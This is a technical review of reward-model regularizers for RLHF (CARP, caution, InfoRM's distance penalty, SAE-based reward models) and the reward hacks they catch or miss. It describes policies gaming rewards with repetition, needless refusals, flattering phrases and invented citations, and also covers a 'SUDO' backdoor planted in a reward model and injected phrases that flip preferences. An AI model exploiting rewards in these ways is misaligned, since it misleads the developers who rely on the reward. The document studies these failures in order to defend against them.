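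The safety results are consistent with this. CARP was less accurate than the ordinary reward model on RewardBench's safety pairs, by 1.5 points when the models had 9 billion parameters and by 4.2 points when they had 2 billion. Lu and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the conflict between following the prompt's intention and refusing it.

To limit the damage, a threshold τ switches off the score term in extreme cases. At τ = 0.005, this affects about 7% of the training data, and those comparisons contribute the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. For the smaller model, safety accuracy was 83.24% with the ordinary reward model, 77.97% with the score term and no threshold, and 79.05% with the threshold, which therefore recovered about a fifth of the lost accuracy.

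The results for other thresholds are harder to interpret. Lu and colleagues explain that a large τ is too permissive, so τ = 1 should be close to having no threshold. Yet safety accuracy at τ = 1 was 65.68%, more than 12 points below the result without a threshold. They ran these tests with two different values of λ, which might account for part of the gap.

The threshold depends on the score, not on whether a request is harmful, so it can exclude an unusual answer to a harmless question and keep a refusal whose score is only moderately high. A refusal that names the request, such as one that gives reasons for not describing how to disable a particular alarm, would have a lower score than a generic one. CARP may therefore favour specific refusals over generic ones, which could be an improvement, but it would still tend to favour compliance over both.

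Wang and colleagues left the safety pairs out of their evaluation of FLIP for the same reason. They suggest reversing the reward for harmful requests, which would penalize an answer if the model can infer the instruction from it. This would fix the direction of the error for those prompts, but it would also penalize a refusal that names the request, and the developer would need a separate, reliable way to decide which requests are harmful.

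## Other reward-model methods that use prediction or reconstruction losses

CARP computes its reconstruction error only during reward-model training. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) describes a method called caution, which computes an error for every candidate response and subtracts it from the reward during best-of-N selection.

### From a curiosity bonus to a penalty

In reinforcement learning, an agent that rarely receives a reward may never learn how to get one. A curiosity bonus rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. Random network distillation (RND), which Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, measures unfamiliarity with two networks. The target network has random weights that never change. The predictor learns to reproduce the target's outputs in situations the agent has already visited, so its error should be low there and high elsewhere. The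 agent receives this error as a bonus.

Subtracting the error instead of adding it gives a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour. This is useful in offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from a fixed set of recorded actions and can't try out others. *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration* (2021) reports that RND performed poorly as a penalty and uses the reconstruction error of a VAE instead. In *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2023), Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues repeated the test and found that RND's error did separate recorded actions from random or noisy ones. The only difference they found in the earlier code was that the predictor had two fewer layers than its target. In *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024), Yang, Tao and colleagues still consider RND's error too imprecise and train the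 predictor on several random networks.

Caution uses part of the reward model as the target. For a prompt x and response y, let T(x, y) be the hidden state after the tenth layer of the frozen reward model, and let P(x, y) be the predictor's estimate of it. The penalty is

α(x, y) = |P(x, y) − T(x, y)|²

and best-of-N keeps the response with the highest value of

r(x, y) − λ·α(x, y)

The predictor trains on up to 5,000 examples from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct writes both the training responses and, later, the candidates. Nobody checks the training responses for correctness, so a low error means that a response is typical of this model, whether it is right or wrong.

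In the experiments, Yu and colleagues rescale rewards and errors to the same spread. They treat λ as a mixing weight, where 0 uses only the reward and 1 uses only the penalty, which implies a score of (1 − λ)r − λα for reward r and error α. They list λ as 0.2 in one place and 0.8 in another, but the main results match those for 0.8, which gives the error four times the weight of the reward.

### Why the penalty works in a simplified model

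Caution is based on pessimism, which means using a low estimate of the reward wherever the estimate is uncertain. Miao and colleagues give a similar justification for the distance penalty in InfoRM. Yu and colleagues analyse a setting where each response is a vector y drawn from a Gaussian. The true reward is linear and depends only on the part of y inside a subspace V. The learned reward is correct inside V but can be wrong outside it, and the predictor trains only on points in V.

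In the linear version, the target outputs W*y and the predictor outputs Wy. Training changes W only in directions that occur in the data. W therefore comes to match W* on V but keeps its random starting values W₀ in every other direction. The remaining error is

|(W₀ − W*)·y⊥|²

where y⊥ is the part of y outside V. If the networks have enough outputs, this is roughly proportional to the squared distance from V. Yu and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple ReLU network.

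If λ is large enough, the penalty outweighs any false reward that y⊥ can add. The gap between the selected response's true reward and the best candidate's then doesn't grow with N, while the best candidate's reward grows as about √(2 log N). Ordinary best-of-N loses a constant share of that reward. If the errors vary as much as the true reward does, the share is 1 − 1/√2, or about 29%.

The analysis assumes that every error in the reward lies outside V, so it doesn't cover false answers that have ordinary features but inflated rewards. Like PCA, the predictor has zero error everywhere in V, however far from the data. The proof covers a penalty based on the unsquared error, but the experiments subtract the squared error. Suppose the false reward is b·d at distance d from V. After subtracting λd², a response at d = b/(2λ) still gains b²/(4λ), so an optimizer could keep some of the false reward.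 The theorem also assumes a target with random weights, which did much worse in the experiments.

### Results with up to 512 candidates

Yu and colleagues tested the GSM8K predictor on new GSM8K problems, on the harder mathematics problems of MATH-500 and on BigBench-Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512, in percent:

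| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3, 71.5 | 11.5, 8.5 | 17.3, 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, 80.3 | 13.6, 11.9 | 22.9, 22.1 |
| Reward and penalty | 82.6, 81.1 | 12.3, 10.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised accuracy at N = 512 by 9.6 points. Yu and colleagues report a 15.5% improvement, but that figure compares caution's peak accuracy with the reward model's accuracy at N = 512. They also say that caution's accuracy rises steadily with N, although it ended 1.5 points below its peak.

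The results for the penalty alone are the most informative about optimization. This rule picks the response with the lowest error out of 512, so it is a mild search for predictable outputs. Exact searches for the most probable text often returned empty outputs, but this search raised accuracy on BigBench-Hard to 22.1%. Accuracy at N = 1 can't have been much above 17.3%, because all three rules return the same response there.

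Much of the gain may come from answer formatting. GSM8K responses were supposed to give the final number after four hash marks. One wrong response ranked first among 1,000 by reward alone and 996th with the penalty. It lacked the hash marks, as did the other two wrong responses that Yu and colleagues show, so we can't tell from these examples whether the bad arithmetic or the missing marks affected the predictor. The reward model's 1.7% on BigBench-Hard also suggests a formatting problem, because many of those questions are multiple choice and guessing would do better. A filter that discards responses without the required ending would be a useful baseline.

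The baselines tested change how best-of-N samples or selects candidates. One limits how far the selection can move from the original model, another chooses at random but favors high rewards, and a third draws a random number of candidates. Caution lost less accuracy than these baselines at large N, and combinations of caution with them were about as stable as caution alone.

The choice of λ mattered more than Yu and colleagues suggest. Accuracy at N = 512 rose from 72.5% with λ = 0.2 to 76.0% with 0.4 and 81.0% with 0.8. With a random target network, the best result was 74.9%, compared with 71.2% for the reward alone. Random targets helped a little at large N, but the reward model's own features helped far more.

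### Bad responses that are easy to predict

A predictor that reproduced the target perfectly would have zero error on every response, good or bad. Caution therefore depends on the predictor having larger errors on unfamiliar responses. Predictors with the same architecture as the target had a training error of 0.127, about half that of simpler ones, but their accuracy at N = 512 was lower (78.4% and 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for the simpler predictors). The differences are small but consistent with Yu and colleagues' explanation that a strong predictor also reproduces the features of unfamiliar responses. Nikulin and colleagues likewise found that a predictor larger than its target sometimes generalized too well to abnormal inputs. A lower training error doesn't imply better detection in these methods, just as it doesn't when an autoencoder's code is made larger.

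The error can also miss differences that the target layer doesn't represent. If the tenth layer has nearly the same hidden state for a correct and an incorrect multiplication, the predictor's error should be about the same for both. The reward model's mistake may also arise in a later layer, from features that look ordinary at the tenth. In a test on 100 problems, accuracy at the largest N rose from 77% with a target at layer 2 to 84% with a target at layer 10. This suggests that deeper features help, but the sample is small.

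Common mistakes would still be a problem even if a layer represented correctness perfectly. If Llama often makes the same error, the predictor learns to predict it during training. A fluent wrong solution in the required format could then have a low penalty and a high reward.

### Selecting a response and training a policy

Best-of-512 can move at most about 5.2 nats from the original model, and every candidate comes from the model whose responses the predictor trained on. Yu and colleagues' results show that among such candidates, low error is a useful sign of quality. They didn't train a policy on r − λα. Such a policy could learn to write responses that Llama would almost never produce, including any with a high reward and an accidentally low error.

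Nikulin and colleagues trained policies against an RND penalty in simulated robot control. Their main difficulty was that the policy failed to lower the penalty enough, which is the opposite of reward hacking. They removed the task reward, so the policy had little to do except lower the penalty. With the usual network design, which joins the situation and the action into one input, the penalty stayed far above its level on recorded actions, and the policy sometimes moved farther from those actions. When they changed the target network so that the situation rescaled and shifted its internal activations, the policy learned to imitate the recorded actions. The complete method performed about as well as methods that use many value networks.

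An error that separates normal from abnormal inputs can therefore still be a poor training signal. This difficulty may not carry over to language models, because the robot policies followed the gradient of the penalty with respect to continuous actions, while language-model policies usually learn from the scores of sampled responses.

### Keeping the ability to generate text

An earlier method uses a prediction loss to improve the reward model itself. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, start from the observation that a new reward layer with random weights can distort a language model's useful features during training. They keep the original text-generating layer next to the reward layer and train both on the same hidden states:

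(1 − λ)·L_reward + λ·L_text

L_reward is the Bradley–Terry loss. In the simplest version, L_text is −log σ(β·log π(y_chosen)), where π(y_chosen) is the model's probability of the preferred response and β is a constant. The log-probability of a whole response is usually a large negative number, so L_text is close to −β·log π(y_chosen), the ordinary loss for learning to predict text. Two other versions also lower the probability of the rejected response relative to the preferred one.

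Yang and colleagues derive these terms by training a reward model against the policy that would exploit it most under a KL penalty. In the derivation, the reward determines the text probabilities. The practical method instead computes the reward and the text probabilities with separate output layers, so the derivation doesn't guarantee that the reward model resists such a policy.

With 40,000 training comparisons and a 2-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 68.8% to 71.5% on data similar to the training data and from 70.3% to 78.7% on HHH-Alignment, a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. With 400,000 comparisons, the gain on HHH-Alignment was 6.4 points instead of 8.4.

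They also tested the method under optimization, using the score from a larger "gold" reward model as a stand-in for true quality. With best-of-405 sampling and 7-billion-parameter reward models, the gold score rose by about 1.5 with the text loss and 0.5 without it. They then trained policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. With the ordinary reward models, the gold score soon began to fall while the learned reward kept rising, but with the text loss both rose. This is stronger evidence about trained policies than the experiments on CARP or caution, although it can't reveal flaws that the gold model shares with the learned reward models.

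The text-generating layer plays no part in scoring, so an unusual response receives no penalty for being hard to predict. Any protection comes from better features in the reward model.

Later studies have compared accuracy rather than resistance to optimization. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists RewardBench 2 scores of 67.7% for an 8-billion-parameter model with a text loss and 71.8% for a Skywork reward model of the same size. The models' training data differ, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the text loss. In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of reward model on the same 1,000 comparisons. Their own method was more accurate than the text-loss method on questions about truthfulness.

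### Sparse features as inputs to the reward

Both 2026 methods build the reward from SAE features. Zhang and colleagues' model, called SARM, first trains an SAE to reconstruct activations from the middle layer of a Llama model. It then discards the decoder and all later layers, freezes the encoder, and computes the reward as a weighted sum of the feature values:

r = Σ w_i·z_i

Because SARM removes the SAE's decoder, it can't compute a reconstruction error for a response. If an unusual response produces activations that the SAE represents poorly, SARM computes the reward without the missing part and doesn't flag the omission.

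The largest SARM scored 73.6% on RewardBench 2. Replacing the pretrained encoder with a random one reduced this to 68.4%, so pretraining the SAE contributed to accuracy. The weights also reveal some possible exploits. An automated description associates one positively weighted feature with ethics and privacy, but the feature also responds to a stock closing line that invites further questions. A policy might add that line to earn reward. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a policy or test for reward hacking.

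SparseRM keeps the 256 decoder directions whose features differ most in frequency between good and bad responses. It measures how strongly the activations point in each direction and passes the results to a small network. Its score doesn't include a reconstruction error either. Liu and colleagues used the scores to filter training data over several rounds, which improved the resulting models.

### Detecting altered responses in sparse features

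*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses SAE features to detect edits that reverse a reward model's preference without changing the meaning of the responses. It tests three kinds of edit:

- For paraphrases, GPT-4o rewrites the words to which the reward is most sensitive, for up to 15 rounds, until the preference flips.
- For injected phrases, a warning follows the better response and an endorsement follows the worse one.
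- For backdoors, the word "SUDO" in the prompt triggers a reversal that someone planted in the reward model's training data.

The detector is a small classifier trained on known edits. Its input is the difference between two responses' average SAE features. The table gives its accuracy on pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data, where chance is 50%:

| Edit | Reward model | Raw activations | SAE features |
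|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Skywork, 8 billion parameters | 50.9% | 94.6% |
| Injected phrase | Skywork, 8 billion parameters | 68.9% | 93.9% |
| Backdoor | Poisoned model, 7 billion parameters | 54.3% | 92.7% |

The SAE's advantage isn't universal. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, raw activations were already enough to detect injected phrases with 98.1% accuracy. The comparison also favours the SAE because the SAE processes each token before averaging, while the baseline averages the raw activations first and so loses information about individual tokens. Principal components also did poorly, but they are linear, so they don't fix this problem. A random non-linear network applied to each token would be a fairer control.

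Accuracy on paraphrases fell from 94.6% to 72.5% when Claude wrote them instead of GPT-4o, so the detector had partly learned the style of one rewriter. New injected phrases reduced accuracy from 93.9% to 83.1%. None of the edits were optimized against the detector, although the paraphrases were optimized against the reward model. An attacker could keep rewriting a response until it received a high reward and evaded detection. The detector also needs two responses to compare, so it can't directly score a single output from a policy.

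Detecting an edit was much easier than correcting its effect. A learned adjustment to the reward restored 81.3% of the preferences reversed by injected phrases but only 20.5% of those reversed by paraphrases. Another correction replaces the activations with the SAE's reconstruction and suppresses 200 suspicious features. On a 4-billion-parameter Skywork model, the version of this correction tuned for paraphrases reduced RewardBench 2 accuracy from 83.0% to 59.6%. Accuracy may have fallen because the features were suppressed or because the SAE failed to reconstruct useful information.

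### Which errors remain when outputs are selected

Of these methods, only caution computes a prediction error for each candidate and uses it when choosing among them. SparseRM and the instability detector could compute the SAE's reconstruction error, but neither uses it as a score.

| Method | What it predicts or rebuilds | Is the error used when selecting outputs? |
|---|---|---|
| CARP | The prompt's embedding, from the response | No, the reward model imitates its effect |
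| Caution | A hidden state of the reward model | Yes |
| Text-generation loss | The words of the preferred response | No |
| SARM | Language-model activations, during SAE training | No, the decoder is gone |
| SparseRM | Language-model activations, during SAE training | No |
| Instability detector | Reward-model activations, during SAE training | No, a classifier uses the features |

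## Penalizing outliers in a compressed reward-model representation

An autoencoder's reconstruction error depends on what the code failed to preserve, not on whether the preserved part is normal, so it can miss a point with an extreme code. The natural alternative is to measure the distance between the code and normal codes. This is especially useful in a reward model, which computes the reward from an internal representation, because a distance in that representation covers the same information that can raise the reward. It also needs no decoder. InfoRM, the system from Miao and colleagues, measures this distance in a representation trained for the purpose.

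### A code that keeps what predicts preferences

InfoRM places a short code s, of 128 or 256 numbers, between the language model and the reward. Let x be a prompt with its response, and let c be the human choice between two responses. Training aims to maximize

I(s; c) − λ_B · I(x; s | c)

where the mutual information I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term rewards codes that predict the choice. The second charges for any other information about the text that the code holds. A code trained this way is called an information bottleneck.

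Neither term can be computed exactly, so Miao and colleagues optimize a bound. For each coordinate of the code, the encoder outputs a mean m_j and a standard deviation v_j. Training adds Gaussian noise ε_j to get s_j = m_j + v_j·ε_j, and a small network g computes the reward r = g(s). The loss is

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) + λ_B · (KL_chosen + KL_rejected)

Each KL term is the divergence between the response's distribution over codes and a standard Gaussian:

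KL = ½ Σ (m_j² + v_j² − 1 − log v_j²)

InfoRM has the same kind of encoder and KL term as a VAE, but its network g only has to predict which response is preferred, while a VAE's decoder has to rebuild the input.

A coordinate incurs no penalty if it has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every response, but it then carries no information. Suppose instead that its mean is 1 for chosen responses and −1 for rejected ones. The penalty is then 0.5 nats per response, which adds 0.1 to the loss for each chosen-rejected pair at λ_B = 0.1, the best value in tests on Llama2-7B. If the coordinate creates a reward gap of 2, the preference loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13, ignoring the noise. A coordinate that recorded whether the answer mentions a city could incur the same penalty without reducing the preference loss, so training would remove it.

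Compression doesn't remove a bad feature that predicts which response was chosen. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) raised this objection in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* and tested it with flattery. In 80% of the training comparisons, they added "Yes, you are right" to the start of one response, and 70% of the time that was the chosen response. They then added the phrase to rejected responses in the test set. The accuracy of a standard reward model fell from 86.4% to 79.7%, while InfoRM's fell from 86.4% to 84.0%. The bottleneck removed much of the phrase's effect on the reward, but not all of it.

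### The distance penalty and the outlier test

Let D be the Mahalanobis distance of a new response's code from the mean code of the original model's responses, before reinforcement learning, using the covariance of those original codes. The policy maximizes r − λ·D, where r is the reward. Miao and colleagues call the penalty information bottleneck latent regularization (IBL), use it in place of a KL penalty, and recommend λ = 0.1.

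Scaling by Σ matters because the original codes vary much more in some directions than in others. A shift of 1 is ten standard deviations in a direction where the codes have a standard deviation of 0.1, but it barely changes the Euclidean distance if the codes spread widely in other directions. In a comparison on Llama2-7B, only the Mahalanobis distance clearly separated hacked responses from the rest. The two groups' Euclidean distances overlapped heavily, and cosine distances were nearly all close to zero.

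Miao and colleagues detect outliers using the fact that D² follows a chi-squared distribution with K degrees of freedom if the K-dimensional codes are Gaussian. This is the distribution of a sum of K squared standard Gaussian values. The test computes the probability of a value at least as large as the observed D² and flags the response if that probability is below 0.01. The Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP) is the share of a policy's responses that the test flags.

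Real codes are only roughly Gaussian, so Miao and colleagues discard the most distant original codes before the test, which may then flag more or less than 1% of ordinary responses. They also transform the codes in a way that preserves local structure and makes hacked responses stand out more. A rise in MOP during training is therefore easier to interpret than its absolute level.

MOP is most informative for a policy that trains on some other reward model. A low MOP after training with the distance penalty is weaker evidence, because the policy was optimized to keep the distance low. In a test of the first case, Miao and colleagues trained a policy on a standard reward model and used MOP to decide when to stop, which gave a better result than training with a KL penalty.

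### Results across four language models

Miao and colleagues trained policies from Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B and examined their responses to prompts from fifteen datasets. GPT-4 labelled a response as hacked if it was severely repetitive, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or strayed far from the question. In every combination of model and dataset, the hacked responses were outliers in InfoRM's compressed representation, while the other responses stayed close to those of the original model.

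Standard reward models had more scattered representations, and their outliers didn't reliably correspond to hacked responses. A developer therefore can't simply add the distance penalty to an existing reward model.

The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred responses from a policy trained with InfoRM and the distance penalty, starting from Llama2-7B. Each cell gives wins, ties and losses in percent:

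| Opponent's training | AlpacaFarm (general instructions) | Anthropic-Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 56.0 / 32.5 / 11.5 | 65.8 / 27.8 / 6.4 |
| Standard reward model with KL penalty | 45.5 / 37.1 / 17.4 | 42.8 / 41.1 / 16.1 |
| InfoRM alone | 28.6 / 43.8 / 27.6 | 39.2 / 44.5 / 16.3 |
| InfoRM with KL penalty | 40.6 / 40.8 / 18.6 | 30.0 / 45.8 / 24.2 |

On AlpacaFarm, the distance penalty added almost nothing to InfoRM. Wins exceeded losses by 1 point, and even with 1,000 prompts that difference would have a standard error of about 2.4 points. The distance penalty's large advantage over the KL penalty must therefore come mostly from the harm the KL penalty did. On Anthropic-Harmless, the distance penalty did help InfoRM, with wins exceeding losses by 23 points. Miao and colleagues explain that InfoRM alone had already eliminated visible hacking on general instructions but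 not on the harmlessness prompts.

These comparisons rely on GPT-4's judgement. *InfoRM*, an earlier version of the work by Miao, Zhang and colleagues, instead scored its policies with a larger "gold" reward model. With 25% of the training labels deliberately reversed, the gold score fell late in training for policies trained with a standard reward model but kept rising for those trained with InfoRM. That version had no distance penalty, so the experiment is evidence only for the bottleneck.

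Li and colleagues also tested the earlier version and found no benefit on nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. A Llama 3.1 model averaged 62.83% before reinforcement learning, 62.80% after training with InfoRM and 63.31% after training with a standard Skywork reward model.

### Ordinary responses are far from the centre

In many dimensions, the densest point of a Gaussian lies far outside its typical set, so the distance penalty, like a likelihood score, rates an atypical point as the best. If the code has 100 coordinates and the original codes are exactly Gaussian, D² averages 100, so an ordinary response has a distance of about 10, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Fewer than one response in ten trillion has a distance below 5.

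Yet the penalty is lowest at the centre. With λ = 0.1, moving from a distance of 10 to the centre improves the policy's objective as much as 1 extra point of reward. The test misses this move because it flags only distances above about 11.7. A two-sided test with the same false-alarm rate would flag distances below 8.2 or above 11.8.

A response at the centre would be average in every respect that the code records, and almost no real response is. It might be a bland answer that fits many prompts, but there may be no text with that code. Miao and colleagues' plots show the penalized policy's responses overlapping with the original ones, which suggests that no collapse occurred. But the plots use t-SNE, which preserves neighbourhoods better than distances, so a histogram of D for the penalized policy would be more informative.

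A two-sided test wouldn't fully solve the problem, because D adds up deviations in all directions. A code that is 10 standard deviations from the mean in one direction and exactly average in the other 99 also has D = 10. If the reward is linear and rises in that direction, this response's reward is 10 standard deviations above average, but it gets the same penalty as an ordinary response. Testing each direction separately would flag it, if any text can produce such a code.

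### The proof that the penalty is pessimistic

Miao and colleagues justify the penalty by showing that r − λ·D is a pessimistic estimate of the reward. They assume that the true reward is linear in the code, r = θᵀs, and that the encoder is fixed. Human comparisons determine θ only approximately, so the true value lies somewhere in an ellipsoid around the estimate θ̂. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions where the training codes vary a lot and wide in directions where they vary little. With the codes centred at zero, the lowest reward that any θ in the ellipsoid gives to a response is

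θ̂ᵀs − √B · D

where B sets the size of the ellipsoid. The penalty is therefore largest where the comparisons reveal least about the reward.

Several of the proof's assumptions don't match the experiments. In the experiments, the reward comes from a non-linear network, and the encoder trains on the same comparisons. The proof also assumes the compared responses are independent samples from the original model, but the experiments use comparisons from Anthropic's dataset, and the original models were trained on different conversations. Two responses to the same prompt are also unlikely to have independent codes. The most important assumption for reward hacking is that the true reward depends only on the code, because this excludes any flaw that isn't recorded in the code.

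The proof also changes the objective by picking a separate worst-case θ for each response. Pessimism about a policy should use a single worst-case θ for all its responses, which penalizes the distance of the policy's average code from the centre. The proof treats the two penalties as equal, but they differ in the 100-dimensional example. The original model's average code is at the centre, so the single-θ penalty is zero, while the per-response penalty is about 10√B. The pull towards the centre therefore comes from choosing θ separately for each response. Penalizing the average code would remove the pull, but outliers in opposite directions would then cancel out.

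In the linear case, the optimum is also sensitive to the penalty weight λ. Let a be the standard deviation of the reward among the original responses. In the best direction, a code at distance D from the centre gains a·D in reward and incurs a penalty of λ·D. If a is greater than λ, the penalized reward keeps rising with distance, and if a is smaller, the centre is optimal. With a penalty on D², the optimum would instead be at a moderate distance, a/(2λ). A reward that levels off would prevent the unlimited rise, which may be why λ = 0.1 worked in practice.

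### What the code leaves out

The best argument for InfoRM is that its reward depends only on the code. Two responses with the same code get the same reward, so a feature that the code drops can't raise the reward by itself, and any change that does raise the reward must also change the code. With a separate anomaly score, such as the one in caution, the reward can depend on features that the score doesn't measure.

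A test for distance from the centre of the compressed representation can limit how much reward a policy gains without being flagged. If the reward never changes by more than 0.5 per unit of distance D, and the test flags responses beyond D = 11.7, an unflagged response can score at most about 5.8 above the reward at the centre.

But a bad response can have an ordinary code. Suppose the people who compared responses preferred answers with citations but rarely checked the citations. The code would then record that an answer has citations, but might not record whether they are real. In that case, an answer with invented citations would have the same code as one with real citations, and therefore the same high reward and low penalty.

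Optimization can also make such answers more common. Inventing a citation is easier than recalling a real one, so a policy rewarded for citations may drift towards inventing them, even though falsehood itself isn't rewarded. A KL penalty would limit this drift somewhat if the original model rarely invents citations. The distance penalty wouldn't limit it, because it doesn't constrain features outside the code.

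Truthfulness is a realistic example of a feature that the code captures poorly. On multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, the four InfoRM reward models had accuracies between 45% and 55%. They beat the corresponding standard reward models by 6 points for Llama2-7B but by less than 1 point for Qwen2.5-7B. Many false answers therefore still receive a higher reward than true ones.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that uses two codes to keep some of the discarded information. The reward depends only on the first code, and training removes information about human preferences from the second. A decoder rebuilds the language model's activations from both codes, and its squared error is part of the training loss. Neither this error nor the second code affects the reward of a finished response,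 but a developer could monitor them for changes that InfoRM's code would miss.

### What labels based on known patterns can show

GPT-4's labels show that three familiar kinds of failure lie far from ordinary responses in InfoRM's compressed representation, so a developer can detect those failures without asking GPT-4 about every response. The result is consistent across fifteen datasets, so it is unlikely to depend on one type of prompt.

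The labels can't show how many other kinds of hacking the distance misses. GPT-4 assigned them by checking for repetition, excessive caution and irrelevance. It wasn't instructed to check facts or given the learned reward, so it would label a fluent answer that endorses a user's false belief as normal, even if the endorsement earned a high reward. If that answer's compressed representation were also ordinary, the plots would show it among the normal responses, and the distance would appear to separate hacked and normal responses perfectly despite missing this one.

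Tasks with checkable answers avoid this problem. Yang and colleagues trained a mathematics model on InfoRM's reward, using the recommended bottleneck settings but apparently not the distance penalty. Average accuracy on two benchmarks fell from 66.9% before reinforcement learning to 48.0% after it. Training on a standard reward model instead gave 67.8%. InfoRM's reward diverged sharply from accuracy during training. Many responses were cut short and lacked a final answer in the required format, a failure that isn't among GPT-4's three patterns.

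The result doesn't hold for every task, since InfoRM did better than the standard reward model in Yang and colleagues' dialogue experiments. But it shows that a policy can exploit a reward that depends only on a compressed code. Yang and colleagues didn't report the Mahalanobis distances of the truncated answers, so it's unknown whether the penalty would have prevented the collapse.

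## Whether reward-model regularizers miss the same outputs

An autoencoder can rebuild an anomaly far from its training data, and a density model can give its highest likelihood to a blank image. Regularizers for reward models rely on related scores, which suggests that they miss the same kinds of output and that a policy in search of reward will find them. This argument needs four premises, and the same outputs have to satisfy all of them:

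1. The regularizer gives some bad outputs a normal score.
2. The reward model overrates some of these outputs.
3. The policy can reach them.
4. Optimization favours them over good outputs.

### The direction of the reward's errors

The diagonal example shows why a blind spot alone does no harm. Its normal points lie between (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the autoencoder's mean squared error at (x₁, x₂) is (x₁ − x₂)²/4. Suppose that outputs get better until x₁ + x₂ reaches 2 and then get worse, but that the reward model trained only on normal points and extrapolates the rise. The policy maximizes

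x₁ + x₂ − λ(x₁ − x₂)²/4

At any point (t, t), the error is zero and the objective is 2t. The policy can therefore increase the objective without limit by moving along the diagonal, whatever the value of λ.

Now suppose that the learned reward is x₁ − x₂, which is zero for every normal point. Writing d for x₁ − x₂, the objective is

d − λd²/4

It peaks at d = 2/λ, where it equals 1/λ. With λ = 10, the policy moves the coordinates 0.2 apart and gains only 0.1. The autoencoder still has the same blind spot. The penalty limits a reward error that points across the diagonal but not one that points along it.

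Even a small component along the diagonal, as in the learned reward (x₁ − x₂) + 0.01(x₁ + x₂), lets the policy gain without limit, though more slowly. The theorem behind caution rules out this case by assumption.

### Bad outputs with normal scores

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath proved that every score has a blind spot, but their proof constructs an artificial source of anomalies, so it leaves open whether realistic outputs fall into the blind spots of these regularizers. For two of the regularizers, published results show that some do.

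CARP is one such regularizer. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that their score helps because chosen answers usually capture the prompt's intention better than rejected ones. But the score agreed with human choices no more often than chance, so about half of the rejected answers scored at least as well as the chosen ones.

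The other is caution. On GSM8K, even the response with the lowest prediction error out of 512 was wrong about a fifth of the time.

No comparable figure exists for InfoRM, because GPT-4 labelled the hacked responses without checking facts.

Known hacks differ greatly in how visible they are. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write stories, using a language model to score each story against a fixed list of criteria. The training reward rose almost to its maximum, but the win rate against the original model did not rise consistently. An index of repeated phrases rose from 11.51 to 13.58, and some stories contained stray non-English tokens. In one, meaningless characters appear where the text should say how long a reporter has covered small-town oddities.

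An 18% rise in repetition across many stories could leave each story with an ordinary likelihood, and severe looping raises the likelihood. A stray token is very improbable, but a score for the whole text can miss it. Suppose token log-probabilities in a 1,000-token story vary independently with a standard deviation of 2 nats. Their total then has a standard deviation of about 63 nats, and a token with a probability of one in 100 million lowers it by only about 18 nats. Checking the least probable token would find the problem.

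Some hacks are visible only across many outputs. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained one model for clinical counselling and another for creative writing, each on a learned reward. By the end of training, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", up from almost none, and almost all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A single reply that begins with "Okay" is harmless, so a score for single responses gives no basis for flagging it. A KL penalty compares distributions, so it increases as the opening becomes more common. If the original share was 1%, the change to 60% implies a KL divergence of at least 2.1 nats.

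| Hack | Low likelihood | Prompt-reconstruction error | Reward-model features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe repetition | Misses it | Depends on the repeated words | InfoRM's distance catches it |
| Padding | Misses it, per word | Catches some of it | Unclear |
| Restating the question | Probably misses it | Probably misses it | Untested |
| Stray foreign tokens | Catches the token, may miss the text | Probably misses them | Untested |
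| One opening phrase everywhere | Misses it | Probably misses it | Untested |
| One theme for every prompt | Probably misses it | Catches it if the theme displaces the prompt's subject | Untested |
| Fluent falsehoods | Usually misses them | Misses them if they are on topic | Misses them if the features don't record truth |

Measurements support the entries for severe repetition, CARP's response to padding, and its failure on mathematical mistakes. The other entries are inferences from how the scores work. Only the row for fluent falsehoods has a likely gap in every column.

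### Bad outputs with inflated rewards

The bad outputs a regularizer misses could be independent of the ones a reward model overrates. If the regularizer missed 1% of bad outputs and the reward model overrated 1%, only one bad output in 10,000 would be both missed and overrated.

The reward model and its regularizer are unlikely to fail independently, however, because both use features from language models, and caution and InfoRM use the reward model's own features. Wang and colleagues explain reward hacking through the Proxy Compression Hypothesis, in which a reward model reduces many qualities to one number. Very different behaviours, such as a valid proof and a fabricated argument, can therefore receive the same score. If the features that the two systems share don't distinguish the proof from the fabricated argument, the regularizer can't either.

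The best objection to this premise is InfoRM, whose reward depends only on its latent code. But a reward model also overrates a bad answer when it doesn't penalize the flaw, as with invented citations.

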